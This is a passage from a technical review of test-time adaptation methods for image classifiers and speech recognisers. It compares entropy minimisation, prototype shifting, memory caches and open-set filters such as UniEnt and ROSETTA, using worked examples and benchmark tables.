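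This step can change the model's label for an image, unlike an entropy step on a single prediction, because the model may label the copies differently from the original. Suppose the model gives a drawing of a mug 45% for "mug" and 55% for "flask". Among the six most confident copies, it gives "mug" 90% on four and 20% on two. The average is 67% for "mug", so the step moves the prototypes in favour of "mug", which may raise the original drawing's probability of "mug" above 50%. If the model had labelled most of the confident copies "flask", the step would have strengthened the mistake.

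Resetting for each image is an important safeguard. Huang and colleagues tested TPT, an older method that is related to TPS but adjusts the caption rather than the prototype. When they stopped resetting it, its accuracy fell below 10% within about 2,000 images and ended near 3%.

### Remembering earlier images

A memory cache uses earlier test images as extra evidence. TDA keeps a few confidently classified images for each predicted class. For a new image, as *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) sets out, it starts from CLIP's ordinary class scores, adds support from similar images in this store, and subtracts a term from a second store of uncertain images. The usual weighting gives class c the extra score

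α Σ_i exp(−β(1 − cos(x, x_i)))

where the sum runs over the stored images x_i that the model assigned to c. Huang and colleagues used three images per class with α = 2 and β = 5. At those settings, a stored image with similarity 0.9 adds 1.2 and one with similarity 0.7 adds 0.4. Suppose CLIP scores the drawing 24.0 for "mug" and 24.8 for "flask", and the drawing has similarity 0.9 to three stored mugs and 0.7 to three stored flasks. The totals become 27.6 and 26.1, and the answer changes to "mug".

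Caching works if the images stored as mugs actually show mugs. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) identifies wrong or missing cache entries as a weakness, and proposes updating the prototypes with information from past images instead of storing the images.

*Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a method called ADAPT. The method keeps up to 16 confidently classified images per class and places each class centre 90% of the way from the text prototype to the average of those images. It also estimates how widely the features spread around the centres. Average accuracy rose from 57.2% to 65.4% on four ImageNet variants and from 25.5% to 28.6% on the most severe ImageNet-C corruptions.

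The memory matters most for estimating the spread. When Zhang and colleagues re-estimated the spread without stored images, accuracy on corrupted images fell to 9.6%. The order of the images also had some effect. Accuracy on corrupted images was 27.3% when the most uncertain ones came first and 29.1% when the easiest came first.

### Corruption and natural shifts on CLIP

Huang and colleagues ran more than 20 methods in one code base, on a CLIP model with a vision transformer. Their "natural shifts" are ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. Their corruption average covers ImageNet-C at the highest severity. Their third group is ten specialised collections, such as aircraft, flowers and satellite images.

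| Method | What it changes | Natural shifts | Corruption | Specialised sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Nothing | 57.2% | 25.5% | 63.8% |
| Tent | Normalisation layers | 57.6% | 26.9% | 64.3% |
| DeYO | Normalisation layers, using images that pass its shape check | 57.9% | 35.0% | 64.3% |
| TPS | Class prototypes, for one image at a time | 63.0% | 27.4% | 65.2% |
| TDA | A memory of earlier images | 58.5% | 27.9% | 66.5% |

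DeYO gained 9.5 points under corruption and 0.7 under natural shifts, while TPS gained 1.9 and 5.8. Huang and colleagues attribute DeYO's result to the low-level image statistics that noise and blur change, much as Burns and Steinhardt do for AdaBN. DeYO adjusts the normalisation layers, close to where this damage occurs. TPS moves prototypes after the image network has finished, when its output vector may no longer contain enough information to separate a mug from a flask.

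Altered copies don't help much with noise either, because every crop of a noisy photograph is also noisy. With Gaussian noise, TPS lowered CLIP's accuracy from 13.3% to 11.0%. ZERO, which also relies on altered copies, lowered it to 3.8%. TPS made a large gain on only one corruption, low contrast, where it raised accuracy from 17.1% to 29.8%.

The choice of layer doesn't fully explain the results, since Tent adjusts the same normalisation layers as DeYO but gained only 1.4 points under corruption. SAR, which also filters its images, reached 31.6%. The choice of images to learn from made more difference than the choice of parameters to change.

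Whether adaptation helps also depends on the type of image network. BATCLIP adapts the normalisation layers of CLIP's image and text networks. It raised accuracy on corrupted images from 25.5% to 30.9% when the image network was a transformer, but with a ResNet-50 it reduced accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2% on corrupted images and from 40.7% to 19.9% under natural shifts. TPS helped with both architectures.

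### How much of the natural-shift gain is about style

Only two of the four natural-shift sets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, change the style of the images. The other two consist of photographs, so these results are not enough to conclude that TPS suits semantic shift and DeYO suits nuisance shift.

TPS also had an advantage in the benchmark because Huang and colleagues followed its original design, which builds prototypes from standard caption templates and class descriptions written by GPT-4, while most other methods started from "a photo of a". Sui and colleagues had found that, on the same four sets, the better captions alone raised accuracy from 57.2% to 59.9%, and shifting the prototypes then raised it to 64.2%.

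Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*, gave every method the same plain caption. TPS still reached 61.8%, compared with 57.2% for CLIP, but most of the gain was on the hard photographs. The table compares TPS with two methods that use earlier test images. ECALP links similar test images in a graph and spreads labels along the links.

| Test set | CLIP | TPS | TDA | ECALP |
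|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 60.8% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 47.8% | 58.2% | 49.2% | 47.4% |
| ImageNet-R (artistic renderings) | 74.0% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch (sketches) | 46.2% | 48.2% | 48.7% | 50.9% |

TPS gained 10.4 points on ImageNet-A and only two or three on each of the other sets. On SigLIP, a model like CLIP with a different training loss, TPS gained 13.5 points on ImageNet-A, 2.2 on ImageNet-R and 1.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Cropping can help with a hard photograph by removing a distracting background or enlarging a small object, but it doesn't change the visual style of a sketch.

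Huang and colleagues' experiments on ImageNet-A support this account. When TPS used all 64 versions of each image instead of the tenth with the most confident predictions, its accuracy fell from 58.5% to 50.8%. Taking 20 gradient steps instead of one added only 0.7 points.

Memory-based methods have the opposite strengths. On the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, ECALP gained 4.7 points and TDA 2.6, against 2.1 for TPS, but ECALP lost slightly on the hard photographs in ImageNet-A. The sketches share a style, so a correctly classified sketch of a mug is good evidence for classifying the next one. The photographs are difficult for different reasons, so one is little help in classifying another.

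EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images of ten types of land, is a more extreme example. A forest looks quite different from above than from the ground, so this is a semantic shift by the definition used here. With the plain caption, TDA raised accuracy from 42.2% to 53.3%, while TPS scored 42.6%. TDA's memory also fills quickly with 8,100 images and only ten classes.

These comparisons depend on details of the set-up. TDA's accuracy on ImageNet-A is 60.1% in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, but 49.2% in Sheng and colleagues' tests and 48.8% in Huang and colleagues' tests. That 11-point spread is larger than nearly every gain on the style sets. Sheng and colleagues complain that most papers copy earlier results for rival methods instead of rerunning those methods under the same conditions.

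The methods that raised accuracy also worsened calibration. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP, Sheng and colleagues measured the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy on ImageNet and the four variants. The gap was 6.1 points without adaptation, 11.5 with TDA and 36.5 with TPS. After adaptation with TPS, an image that the model labels a mug with 90% confidence has much less than a 90% chance of showing one.

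### Harm under mild corruption

Adaptation can harm a model even when the nuisance shift is mild. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) tested statistics adaptation, Tent and EATA on CIFAR-10-C. They used 75 separate conditions, covering 15 corruptions at five severities, with 10,000 images and a fresh source model for each condition.

On average, new statistics raised accuracy by 12.2 points, Tent by 13.3 and EATA by 12.3. The source model did worst on the most severe impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values over the image. Tent raised accuracy there from 27.1% to 67.0%.

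But Tent did worse than the source model in 6 of the 75 conditions: brightness at severities 1 to 3, and fog, contrast and defocus blur at severity 1. The other two methods did worse in the same 6 and in fog at severity 2. The source model's accuracy was already at least 90% in all of these conditions. The losses were small. Under the mildest brightness change, accuracy fell by 1.1 points with Tent and 0.8 with new statistics.

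Most of these results fit a simple explanation. Re-estimating statistics loses some accuracy even when nothing has changed. In Burns and Steinhardt's test, it lowered accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images by two points. The benefit grows with the damage that the new statistics can undo, so it is smaller than the loss in very mild fog and many times larger in heavy noise. When predictions are already mostly right, Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest, Tent's sharpening has little room to help and some room to overshoot. If this explanation is right, the strength of a nuisance shift matters as well as its type, and adaptation is most likely to do harm when the source model already does well.

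EATA's results are weak evidence about entropy minimisation because the method was nearly inactive. Its accuracy differed from that of plain statistics adaptation by 0.09 points on average. The likely reason is its filter against repetitive images, which discards an image if its prediction is too similar to the running average of earlier predictions. Guha Majumdar and Saha set the cutoff at a cosine similarity of 0.05. With ten equally common classes, the running average is about 10% for each class, and a fully confident prediction has a similarity of 1/√10, or about 0.32, to it, so the filter would discard almost every image after the first batches. With 1,000 classes, the similarity is about 0.03, and the image would pass.

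The study covers one network and one benchmark, with all classes equally common, so the 6 or 7 conditions don't give a general rate of harm. Guha Majumdar and Saha also ran each method without resets through 256 batches of severe corruption, about 51,000 images, and found no collapse. Press and colleagues saw ETA fail on a far longer stream.

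## Speech recognition: background noise compared with accent

Researchers have often tested the same speech recogniser and adaptation method on both noisy and accented recordings. In the terms used here, noise is a nuisance shift and an accent is mostly a semantic shift. Entropy minimisation usually lowers the error rate on both. With an older type of recogniser it helped more on noisy speech, but with Whisper, a newer one, it helped about equally on both.

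### Adapting to one utterance, frame by frame

The standard measure, word error rate, is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the transcript into the correct text, divided by the number of words in the correct text. A recogniser that writes "I cot the bus" for "I caught the bus" has one wrong word in four, an error rate of 25%. The rate can exceed 100% because inserted words count as errors.

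Most early experiments used wav2vec 2.0, a network fine-tuned on English audiobooks from the LibriSpeech collection. It divides a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every letter, a few special symbols and a "blank", which stands for no letter. Merging repeated letters and then deleting the blanks gives the text, so the frames "c, c, blank, o, t, t" become "cot". Each frame is a classification problem, so a single utterance provides a batch of them.

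Lin, Li and Lee (2022), in *Listen, Adapt, Better WER*, were the first to apply test-time adaptation to speech recognition. Their method, SUTA, takes ten steps on each utterance, transcribes it, and goes back to the source model before the next one. Its loss has two parts:

L = 0.3 · L_em + 0.7 · L_mcc

L_em is the entropy of the frames, excluding those where the blank is the most likely symbol, because blanks would otherwise dominate. L_mcc, the "class confusion", multiplies the probabilities of every pair of different symbols and sums the products. For one frame this is 1 − Σp², which is 0 when the model is certain and 0.5 when it is split evenly between two letters. Minimizing either loss therefore favors confident predictions, and using either one alone worked nearly as well as using both.

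Temperature smoothing mattered much more. SUTA divides the model's scores by 2.5 before computing the loss, which flattens the probabilities. With two classes, this moves the peak of the entropy gradient from about 82% confidence to about 98%, so the most confident frames have the most influence on the update. On CHiME-3, which contains newspaper sentences with noise from cafés, buses and streets, the unadapted model's error rate was 31.2%. SUTA reduced it to 29.9% without smoothing and to 25.0% with it. SUTA also reduced the error rate on clean audiobooks from 8.6% to 7.3%.

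Liu and colleagues went the other way and gave uncertain frames more weight. Image methods such as SAR skip uncertain inputs, but about 59% of wav2vec 2.0's non-blank frames had high entropy in their tests, so a filter would discard much of the speech. SAR did worse than Tent on noisy speech, which supports them. Their method, CEA, gives each non-blank frame the weight

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−E(x)))

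where E(x) is the frame's entropy. A certain frame gets 0.5 and a very uncertain one nearly 1. In a second stage, CEA minimises entropy again and penalises neighbouring frames for having different features, because a speech sound usually lasts for several frames. Although SUTA and CEA favour opposite kinds of frame, their error rates were within a point of each other on most tests.

### Noise, accents and singing on wav2vec 2.0

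Liu and colleagues removed each stage in turn to measure its contribution. Removing the entropy-weighted first stage raised the error rate from 24.0% to 35.9% under Gaussian noise, from 23.0% to 26.9% for accents and from 50.1% to 54.5% for singing. Removing the comparison of neighbouring frames raised it by about a percentage point or less in each case. Liu and colleagues conjecture that Gaussian noise alters every frame in the same way, while an accent may alter only some frames. For example, a speaker may pronounce a vowel differently from the training speakers but most consonants the same way, so no single adjustment suits the whole utterance. Burns and Steinhardt make a similar distinction between even and uneven shifts in their analysis of normalisation statistics.

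However, the three conditions are not matched. The unadapted model's error rate was 39.5% under that level of noise and 60.1% for singing, and Liu and colleagues do not report it for the accent test. The second stage also contains an entropy term, so removing the first stage does not remove all entropy minimisation.

Their other results allow a closer comparison. The accented speech comes from L2-Arctic, in which non-native English speakers read sentences aloud. The accent row below is a simple average over 20 of its speakers, whose first languages are Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The environmental sounds are at the mildest level tested.

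| Shift | Unadapted error | Error with CEA | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, second of five levels | 24.4% | 16.2% | 34% |
| Air conditioner | 28.1% | 17.5% | 38% |
| Typing | 26.2% | 17.5% | 33% |
| Shutting door | 19.2% | 14.8% | 23% |
| Accents | 22.7% | 18.8% | 17% |
| Babble of voices | 66.6% | 55.5% | 17% |
| Singing | 60.1% | 50.1% | 17% |

At a similar starting error, CEA removed about twice the share of errors under Gaussian noise that it did for accents. Part of that gap may come from tuning, because Liu and colleagues chose the method's settings on LibriSpeech with Gaussian noise at this level. The environmental sounds fit the conjecture fairly well. The steady hum of an air conditioner gave the largest gain, while a door and babbling voices, which vary from moment to moment, gave smaller ones. Typing is an exception, since it also comes in bursts.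 If the conjecture is right, unevenness is what hurts adaptation, and both accents and some kinds of noise are uneven.

Some direct evidence supports the claim about noise. *E-BATS* (Dong, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) compares wav2vec-style features of clean and noisy speech and finds that the change in their mean was up to 7.8 times the change in their covariance. The method therefore adds the same learned vector to every frame. The paper also reports that entropy minimisation on its own can be trivially solved by predicting a blank for every frame.

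Methods that reset after each utterance lose anything they learned about the conditions. Lin, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech*, tried letting SUTA's updates accumulate, but the model collapsed severely when they took more than one step per utterance. Their alternative, DSUTA, starts each utterance from a second set of parameters that is updated only once every five utterances. With noise from neighbours, its error rate was 36.3%, while SUTA's was above 100%. A speaker's accent usually stays the same from one utterance to the next, so accumulating updates might help with accents too, but they tested only noise.

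### Whisper and other models that produce one token at a time

Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of speech, works differently from wav2vec 2.0. One part encodes the recording, and a second part writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the entropy of a whole transcript depends on which sequence of tokens the model chooses, and there are far too many possible sequences to list.

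A common shortcut is to produce one transcript, hold it fixed, and lower the entropy at each of its positions. *SGEM* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) chooses the transcript with a beam search, which tracks several partial transcripts and returns the most probable one. SGEM lowered average error on three kinds of recogniser, but with noise from neighbours and a language model assisting the search, it raised wav2vec 2.0's error rate from 91.6% to 106.7%.

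Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Entropy Minimization in Test-Time Adaptation for Autoregressive Models*, showed that the shortcut leaves out half of the gradient. Let π(y) be the probability of a transcript y, and Ĥ(y) the sum of the entropies at each of its positions. The model's entropy is the average of Ĥ(y) over transcripts drawn from π, and its gradient is

∇H = E[Ĥ(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇Ĥ(y)]

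The first term makes the model less likely to produce transcripts with high entropy. The second term sharpens the model's choices along each transcript, which is all the shortcut does.

In one example, Whisper transcribed "he was an athlete and a giant" as "he was in a fleet and agent". Suppose that after "he was" the model gives "in" 60% and "an" 40%, and that the rest of the transcript has an entropy of 2.0 after "in" and 0.5 after "an". The shortcut follows "in" and makes it more probable. The first term of the full gradient compares the two paths and moves probability towards "an", because the rest of the transcript is less uncertain after it. This comparison needs several transcripts. With only one, the first term was so erratic that the shortcut did better.

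Huang and colleagues adapted the layer-normalisation parameters of Whisper's base model for ten steps per utterance, using 16 transcripts at each step, and reset the model after each utterance. Their shortcut, "Greedy-EM", picks the most likely token each time. The table gives word error rates for all six accents in L2-Arctic and the average over ten kinds of noise.

| Speech | Unadapted | Greedy | Full gradient, random transcripts | Full gradient, beam search |
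|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic accent | 19.22% | 18.45% | 16.21% | 15.54% |
| Mandarin accent | 22.71% | 19.67% | 18.83% | 18.84% |
| Hindi accent | 10.39% | 10.27% | 9.30% | 8.63% |
| Korean accent | 14.56% | 14.23% | 12.45% | 11.86% |
| Spanish accent | 18.31% | 19.47% | 17.57% | 15.19% |
| Vietnamese accent | 30.89% | 30.53% | 27.95% | 27.17% |
| All accents | 19.35% | 18.77% | 17.05% | 16.21% |
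| All noises | 22.53% | 21.91% | 20.77% | 19.15% |

The greedy version lowered the average error on accents by 0.58 points, but almost all of that came from the Mandarin speakers. The average over the other five groups improved by less than 0.1 points, and the error rate rose for Spanish speakers. With background noise, the error rate fell slightly for all ten noises. The greedy version was therefore less reliable on accents than on noise, though no worse on average.

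The full gradient helped every accent. With random transcripts, it removed 12% of the errors on accented speech and 8% of those on noisy speech. With beam search, it removed 16% and 15%. This differs sharply from the result on wav2vec 2.0. Whisper was trained on much broader data than audiobooks, and Huang and colleagues chose their settings on Common Voice, a crowdsourced set of recordings, instead of on noisy speech. Some of the gain in the last column comes from beam search itself. Without adaptation, beam search lowered the error for Spanish speakers from 18.31% to 17.03%, and adaptation then lowered it to 15.19%.

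Test-time adaptation can also help models that take a spoken recording together with a written instruction. *SLM-TTA* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Phi-4-Multimodal, which has 5.6 billion parameters. Under background noise, the error rate fell from 5.83% to 4.99% when the model learned only from tokens with at least 80% confidence. With added reverberation, which is much harder, it fell from 32.73% to 26.32%, and the best setting used every token. The study did not test accents.

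### Confident transcripts of the wrong word

Noise often makes a recogniser spread its probability over several letters, so its entropy is high, and the clearer frames in the utterance can help it choose between them. With an accent that merges "caught" and "cot", the model may assign 90% probability to the wrong word even though the sound is clear, and entropy minimisation then raises that probability. This may be what happened with the Spanish speakers, although Huang and colleagues do not give a cause.

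A language model can often correct such an error because it estimates how likely a sentence is as English, regardless of the sound. In rescoring, a common technique that changes no parameters of the recogniser, the system picks the transcript y with the highest value of

log p(y|x) + 0.5 log p_LM(y)

where p(y|x) comes from the recogniser and p_LM(y) from the language model. Suppose the recogniser gives "I cot the bus" 90% and "I caught the bus" 10%. The second transcript wins if the language model rates it more than 81 times as likely, which is easily the case. If adaptation has first raised "cot" to 99%, the factor has to be more than 9,801.

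*SUTA-LM* (Huang, Lin and Lee, 2025) found that adaptation does interfere with rescoring in this way. The experiments used wav2vec 2.0 with ten noises and the six accents of L2-Arctic. The figures below are simple averages of the paper's word error rates.

| Method | Ten noises | Six accents |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 32.0% | 23.3% |
| SUTA | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Rescoring only | 26.2% | 17.2% |
| SUTA, then rescoring | 23.1% | 18.6% |
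| SUTA-LM | 22.4% | 16.7% |

SUTA did better than rescoring on noise but worse on accents. Running SUTA first improved the results of rescoring on noise but worsened them on accents. The best number of adaptation steps before rescoring was 8 for Gaussian noise and 1 for the Spanish accent. SUTA-LM, which combines the two methods, discards steps at which the recogniser's confidence is still low, then keeps the one whose transcript is most probable under the language model. Replacing the language model's choice with a random one raised the error rate from 15.1% to 16.3% for Spanish speakers but only from 27.0% to 27.4% under Gaussian noise.

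A model can also be confident but wrong under noise. In *Boosting ASR Robustness via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning with Audio-Text Semantic Rewards*, Fang, Xie and Liu (2026) tested Whisper's smallest version on the 100 noisy recordings where it was most confident. Its error rate was 83.61%, worse than on the full test set, and SUTA raised it to 122.37%. Rates this high suggest many inserted words, perhaps from Whisper's occasional repetition loops. In tests by Huang, Yu and colleagues, the transcript of one recording was a string of fives.

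### Corrections and scores from a second model

*LI-TTA* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model during adaptation, whereas rescoring uses one only at the end. The method prompts the chat model OpenChat 3.5 to correct the recogniser's transcript, taking account of pronunciation and context. The update combines SGEM's loss with one that trains the recogniser towards the corrected text. This fixed errors that sound close to the right words, such as "car go" for "cargo" and "leaping" for "sleeping".

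Fang and colleagues' method, ASR-TRA, generates several transcripts and scores each with CLAP, a model that measures how well a text matches a recording. These scores replace the recogniser's confidence as the training signal. The update makes transcripts with above-average scores more likely, and also adjusts four learned vectors that Whisper takes as input before it generates text. The model resets after each utterance.

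| Recogniser | Method | Noise | Accents |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | Unadapted | 43.8% | 17.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | SGEM | 35.2% | 14.4% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | LI-TTA | 33.6% | 13.1% |
| Whisper-Tiny | Unadapted | 32.7% | 32.1% |
| Whisper-Tiny | SUTA | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| Whisper-Tiny | SGEM | 30.2% | 31.4% |
| Whisper-Tiny | ASR-TRA | 28.6% | 28.2% |

(The wav2vec 2.0 rows come from Yoon and colleagues, with nine kinds of noise, and the Whisper rows from Fang and colleagues, with eight.)

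The language model's corrections removed a further 9% of SGEM's errors on accents and 5% on noise. More than half of the improvement on noise came from one sound, airport announcements. The accent result comes from one speaker per first language. Yoon and colleagues also kept only sentences that GPT-2, an older language model, scored as fairly predictable, which favours any method that relies on predictable sentences.

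On Whisper-Tiny, the confidence-based methods did little for accents. SUTA slightly increased the average error, and the error for Arabic speakers rose from 32.74% to 35.94%. SUTA was designed for frame-by-frame recognisers, so this is not a fair test of entropy minimisation on Whisper. ASR-TRA reduced the error for Arabic speakers to 22.92%, its largest improvement on any accent, but increased the error for Korean speakers from 13.42% to 13.76%. Overall, ASR-TRA removed about 12% of the errors on both noise and accents.

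CLAP's scores are a rough guide to transcript quality. Their rank correlation with word error rate was −0.43, where −1 would be perfect. Under Gaussian noise, adding a score from DeepSeek V3, a large language model, lowered Whisper-Tiny's error rate from 36.65% to 35.49%, but increased the time per utterance from about half a second to more than four seconds. Fang and colleagues did not report results for that combination on accented speech, where evidence about meaning can help most.

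## Inputs from classes the model does not know

In most of the experiments so far, every input had a correct label on the model's list. A camera in use offers no such guarantee. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization*, give the example of a model that labels every pixel of a street scene and that never saw a guardrail in training. On new roads it labels guardrails as road, and entropy minimisation then makes it more confident in that answer. They were the first to study this setting, open-set test-time adaptation, in which known classes arrive in a changed form together with unknown classes, usually under the same noise or weather. (Papers in this area call the arrival of unknown classes "semantic shift".)

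### A corkscrew in the batch

Suppose the household model, which knows only mugs, kettles, flasks and hammers, receives a photograph of a corkscrew. It returns 40% for "flask", 30% for "hammer", 20% for "mug" and 10% for "kettle". The entropy H is 1.28, close to the maximum of 1.39, so the model is rightly unsure. With several classes, an entropy-minimising step changes the score of class c in proportion to

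p_c (log p_c + H)

The step is positive for any class whose probability is above e^(−H), here about 28%. It is +0.15 for "flask", +0.02 for "hammer", −0.07 for "mug" and −0.10 for "kettle". After enough steps, the model gives "flask" a probability close to 1 for the corkscrew. *OVANet* (2021), a domain adaptation method, is based on the observation that lowering entropy in this kind of classifier necessarily pulls unlabelled inputs towards the known classes.

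The corkscrew also affects predictions for objects that the model does know, because all images share the parameters that Tent changes. If the model predicted "flask" mainly because of the corkscrew's shiny steel, the update strengthens the response to steel, and a steel kettle in the next batch also gets a higher score for "flask". The corkscrew also contributes to the batch mean and variance, so it distorts the normalisation of every other image in its batch.

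### Measuring recognition and rejection

A model in this setting has to classify the known inputs correctly and reject the unknown ones. Accuracy on the known inputs measures the first task. To reject inputs, the model needs a score, such as its confidence, that should be higher for known inputs, and a cutoff below which it rejects the input.

AUROC measures the score without fixing a cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen known input scores higher than a randomly chosen unknown one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The false positive rate at 95% is the share of unknown inputs that the model accepts when the cutoff is set so that it accepts 95% of known inputs. The open-set classification rate (OSCR) measures both how well the model rejects unknown inputs and how well it classifies known ones. It is the area under the curve that plots, across all cutoffs, the share of known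 inputs that the model both accepts and classifies correctly against the share of unknown inputs that it accepts.

A method can classify inputs from known classes accurately and still fail to reject inputs from unknown ones. Tent never rejects an input, so a model that knows mugs but not corkscrews will give every corkscrew a wrong label, even if it classifies mugs accurately.

### Dropping inputs that lose confidence

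Lee and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10-C images with an equal number of house-number photographs that had the same corruption, and measured error only on the CIFAR images. The model went through all 15 corruptions once, one after another, without being reset.

| Method | Known only, 1 pass | With unknown, 1 pass | Known only, 50 passes | With unknown, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
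| New statistics | 14.5% | 15.7% | 14.5% | 15.7% |
| Tent | 12.6% | 27.8% | 45.8% | 85.2% |
| Tent with their filter | 12.4% | 14.9% | 14.1% | 15.8% |

The house numbers raised the error by 1.2 points with new statistics and by 15.2 points with Tent, so most of the damage comes from the entropy updates, not the distorted means and variances. In one pass, Tent went from better than the source model to much worse. After 50 passes, its error was close to 90%, the error rate of random guessing with ten classes.

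Lee and colleagues based the filter on a comparison of Tent's gradients for images with the same predicted label. The gradients of correctly classified images pointed in similar directions, while those of misclassified images did not. The correctly classified images therefore dominate the shared update, and the model's confidence on the others often falls even though the loss was meant to raise it. The filter keeps an input only if the adapted model gives the source model's predicted class at least as much probability as the source model did. If the source model gave the corkscrew 40% for "flask" and the adapted model gives it 35%, the filter leaves the corkscrew out of the next update.

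After 50 passes, this change in confidence separated correct from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 89.4%, compared with 58.3% for the adapted model's confidence alone. The filter requires one extra run of the source model per input.

The filter mainly prevents harm. After 50 passes with unknown inputs, Tent with the filter had the same error as new statistics alone, and nearly the same error on CIFAR-100-C (42.6% and 42.7%). The filter also depends on correct predictions outnumbering wrong ones. SWR, which updates all the model's parameters, reached 90.6% error with unknown inputs, and the filter reduced this only to 72.6%.

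The proportion of unknown inputs also matters. Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, ran the same filter on ImageNet-C mixed with corrupted images from ImageNet-O, a collection of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 40.1% when a quarter of each batch was unknown and 35.0% when three quarters were. They also sent the unknown images in separate batches, as might happen when a camera points at something unfamiliar for a while. They conclude that batches mixing known and unknown inputs are the main difficulty, but their figures don't support that very well, because the arrangement made little difference at equal proportions. With three unknown batches for each known one, accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 35.0% when the same proportion was mixed within each batch.

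### Lowering entropy for one group and raising it for the other

If adaptation skips an input from an unknown class, such as a corkscrew, the model stays as unsure about it as before. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) trains on such inputs instead. Its method, UniEnt, splits each batch into inputs that seem to come from known classes and inputs that don't, then lowers the model's entropy on the first group and raises it on the second.

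To sort the batch, it compares each image's features in the frozen source model with a prototype for each class, for which it takes the weights of the final classifier. The score is the highest cosine similarity to any prototype. In their tests the scores formed two humps, one mostly of known inputs and one mostly of unknown inputs. UniEnt fits a normal curve to each hump and assigns every input to the likelier one. The loss is then

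L = H_known − λ₁ H_unknown − λ₂ H(p̄)

where the first two terms are the average entropies of the two groups. The last is the entropy of the batch's average prediction p̄, and it discourages the model from assigning everything to one class. For the corkscrew, the step now has the opposite sign, so "flask" falls, "kettle" rises, and the probabilities move towards 25% each. A variant, UniEnt+, weights each input by its estimated probability of being known instead of forcing a choice.

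On CIFAR-10-C with house numbers as the unknown classes, Tent's accuracy was 79.4% and its AUROC 65.4%, both below the source model's 81.7% and 77.9%. UniEnt reached 84.3% and 92.3%. Gao and colleagues measured UniEnt's steps separately. Lowering entropy for the likely known group alone gave 85.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 81.8%. Also raising entropy for the other group increased AUROC by 10.5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points.

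The weight λ₂ must be chosen carefully. When UniEnt+ was combined with Lee and colleagues' filter on CIFAR-100-C, increasing λ₂ from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 43.7%, and at test time there are no labels with which to detect such a drop.

Li and Shelhamer tried a simpler remedy that needs no sorting. They replaced the usual output, in which the class probabilities sum to 100%, with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so the corkscrew can get 5% for every class. This required retraining the final layer on labelled source data. With these outputs, Tent's AUROC on CIFAR-10-C rose from 70.0% to 83.0%, while its accuracy fell only from 85.3% to 85.1%. The starting figures differ from Gao and colleagues' because Li and Shelhamer used a different network and different resets between corruptions. On ImageNet-C, without resets, Tent's accuracy was 7.0% with the new outputs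 and 5.6% with ordinary ones, both well below the source model's 18.2%.

### The conflict between the two objectives

Raising entropy for inputs from unknown classes and lowering it for the rest works if the two groups can be told apart. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, tested how accurately existing methods do this. They took several scores that the methods use and, for entropy and energy (a confidence score computed from the raw class scores), used the true answers to find the best cutoff. Even so, no method sorted more than 76% of inputs correctly on CIFAR-10-C, 71% on CIFAR-100-C, 67% on ImageNet-C or 61% on Tiny-ImageNet-C. At 76% accuracy, 48 images in a batch of 200 push the model in the wrong direction. For example, a foggy mug sorted as unknown makes the model less confident about mugs, and a corkscrew mistaken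 for a flask and sorted as known makes it more confident about flasks.

A second problem occurs even when the sorting is right. The score of class y is

‖w_y‖ · ‖a‖ · cos θ_y

where a is the image's feature vector, w_y is the classifier's weight vector for the class, and θ_y is the angle between them. Tent keeps w_y fixed, so a model can become more confident either by turning a towards w_y or by making a longer. Suppose the two leading scores are 1.0 and 0.5, which gives the first class 62% if there are only two. Doubling the length of a makes them 2.0 and 1.0, and the first class gets 73%, although the image looks no more like that class than before. Zhao and colleagues measured the features during adaptation and found that they grew longer for all inputs, known and unknown. Length is normally a useful sign of an unknown input, because classifiers tend to give unfamiliar images shorter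 features.

ROSETTA keeps entropy minimisation for the likely known inputs but replaces entropy maximisation with two other losses. For likely known inputs, an angular loss, 1 − cos(a, μ_c), turns the features towards a running average μ_c for their predicted class and ignores the features' length. For likely unknown inputs, a second loss shortens the features, which lowers all their class scores together.

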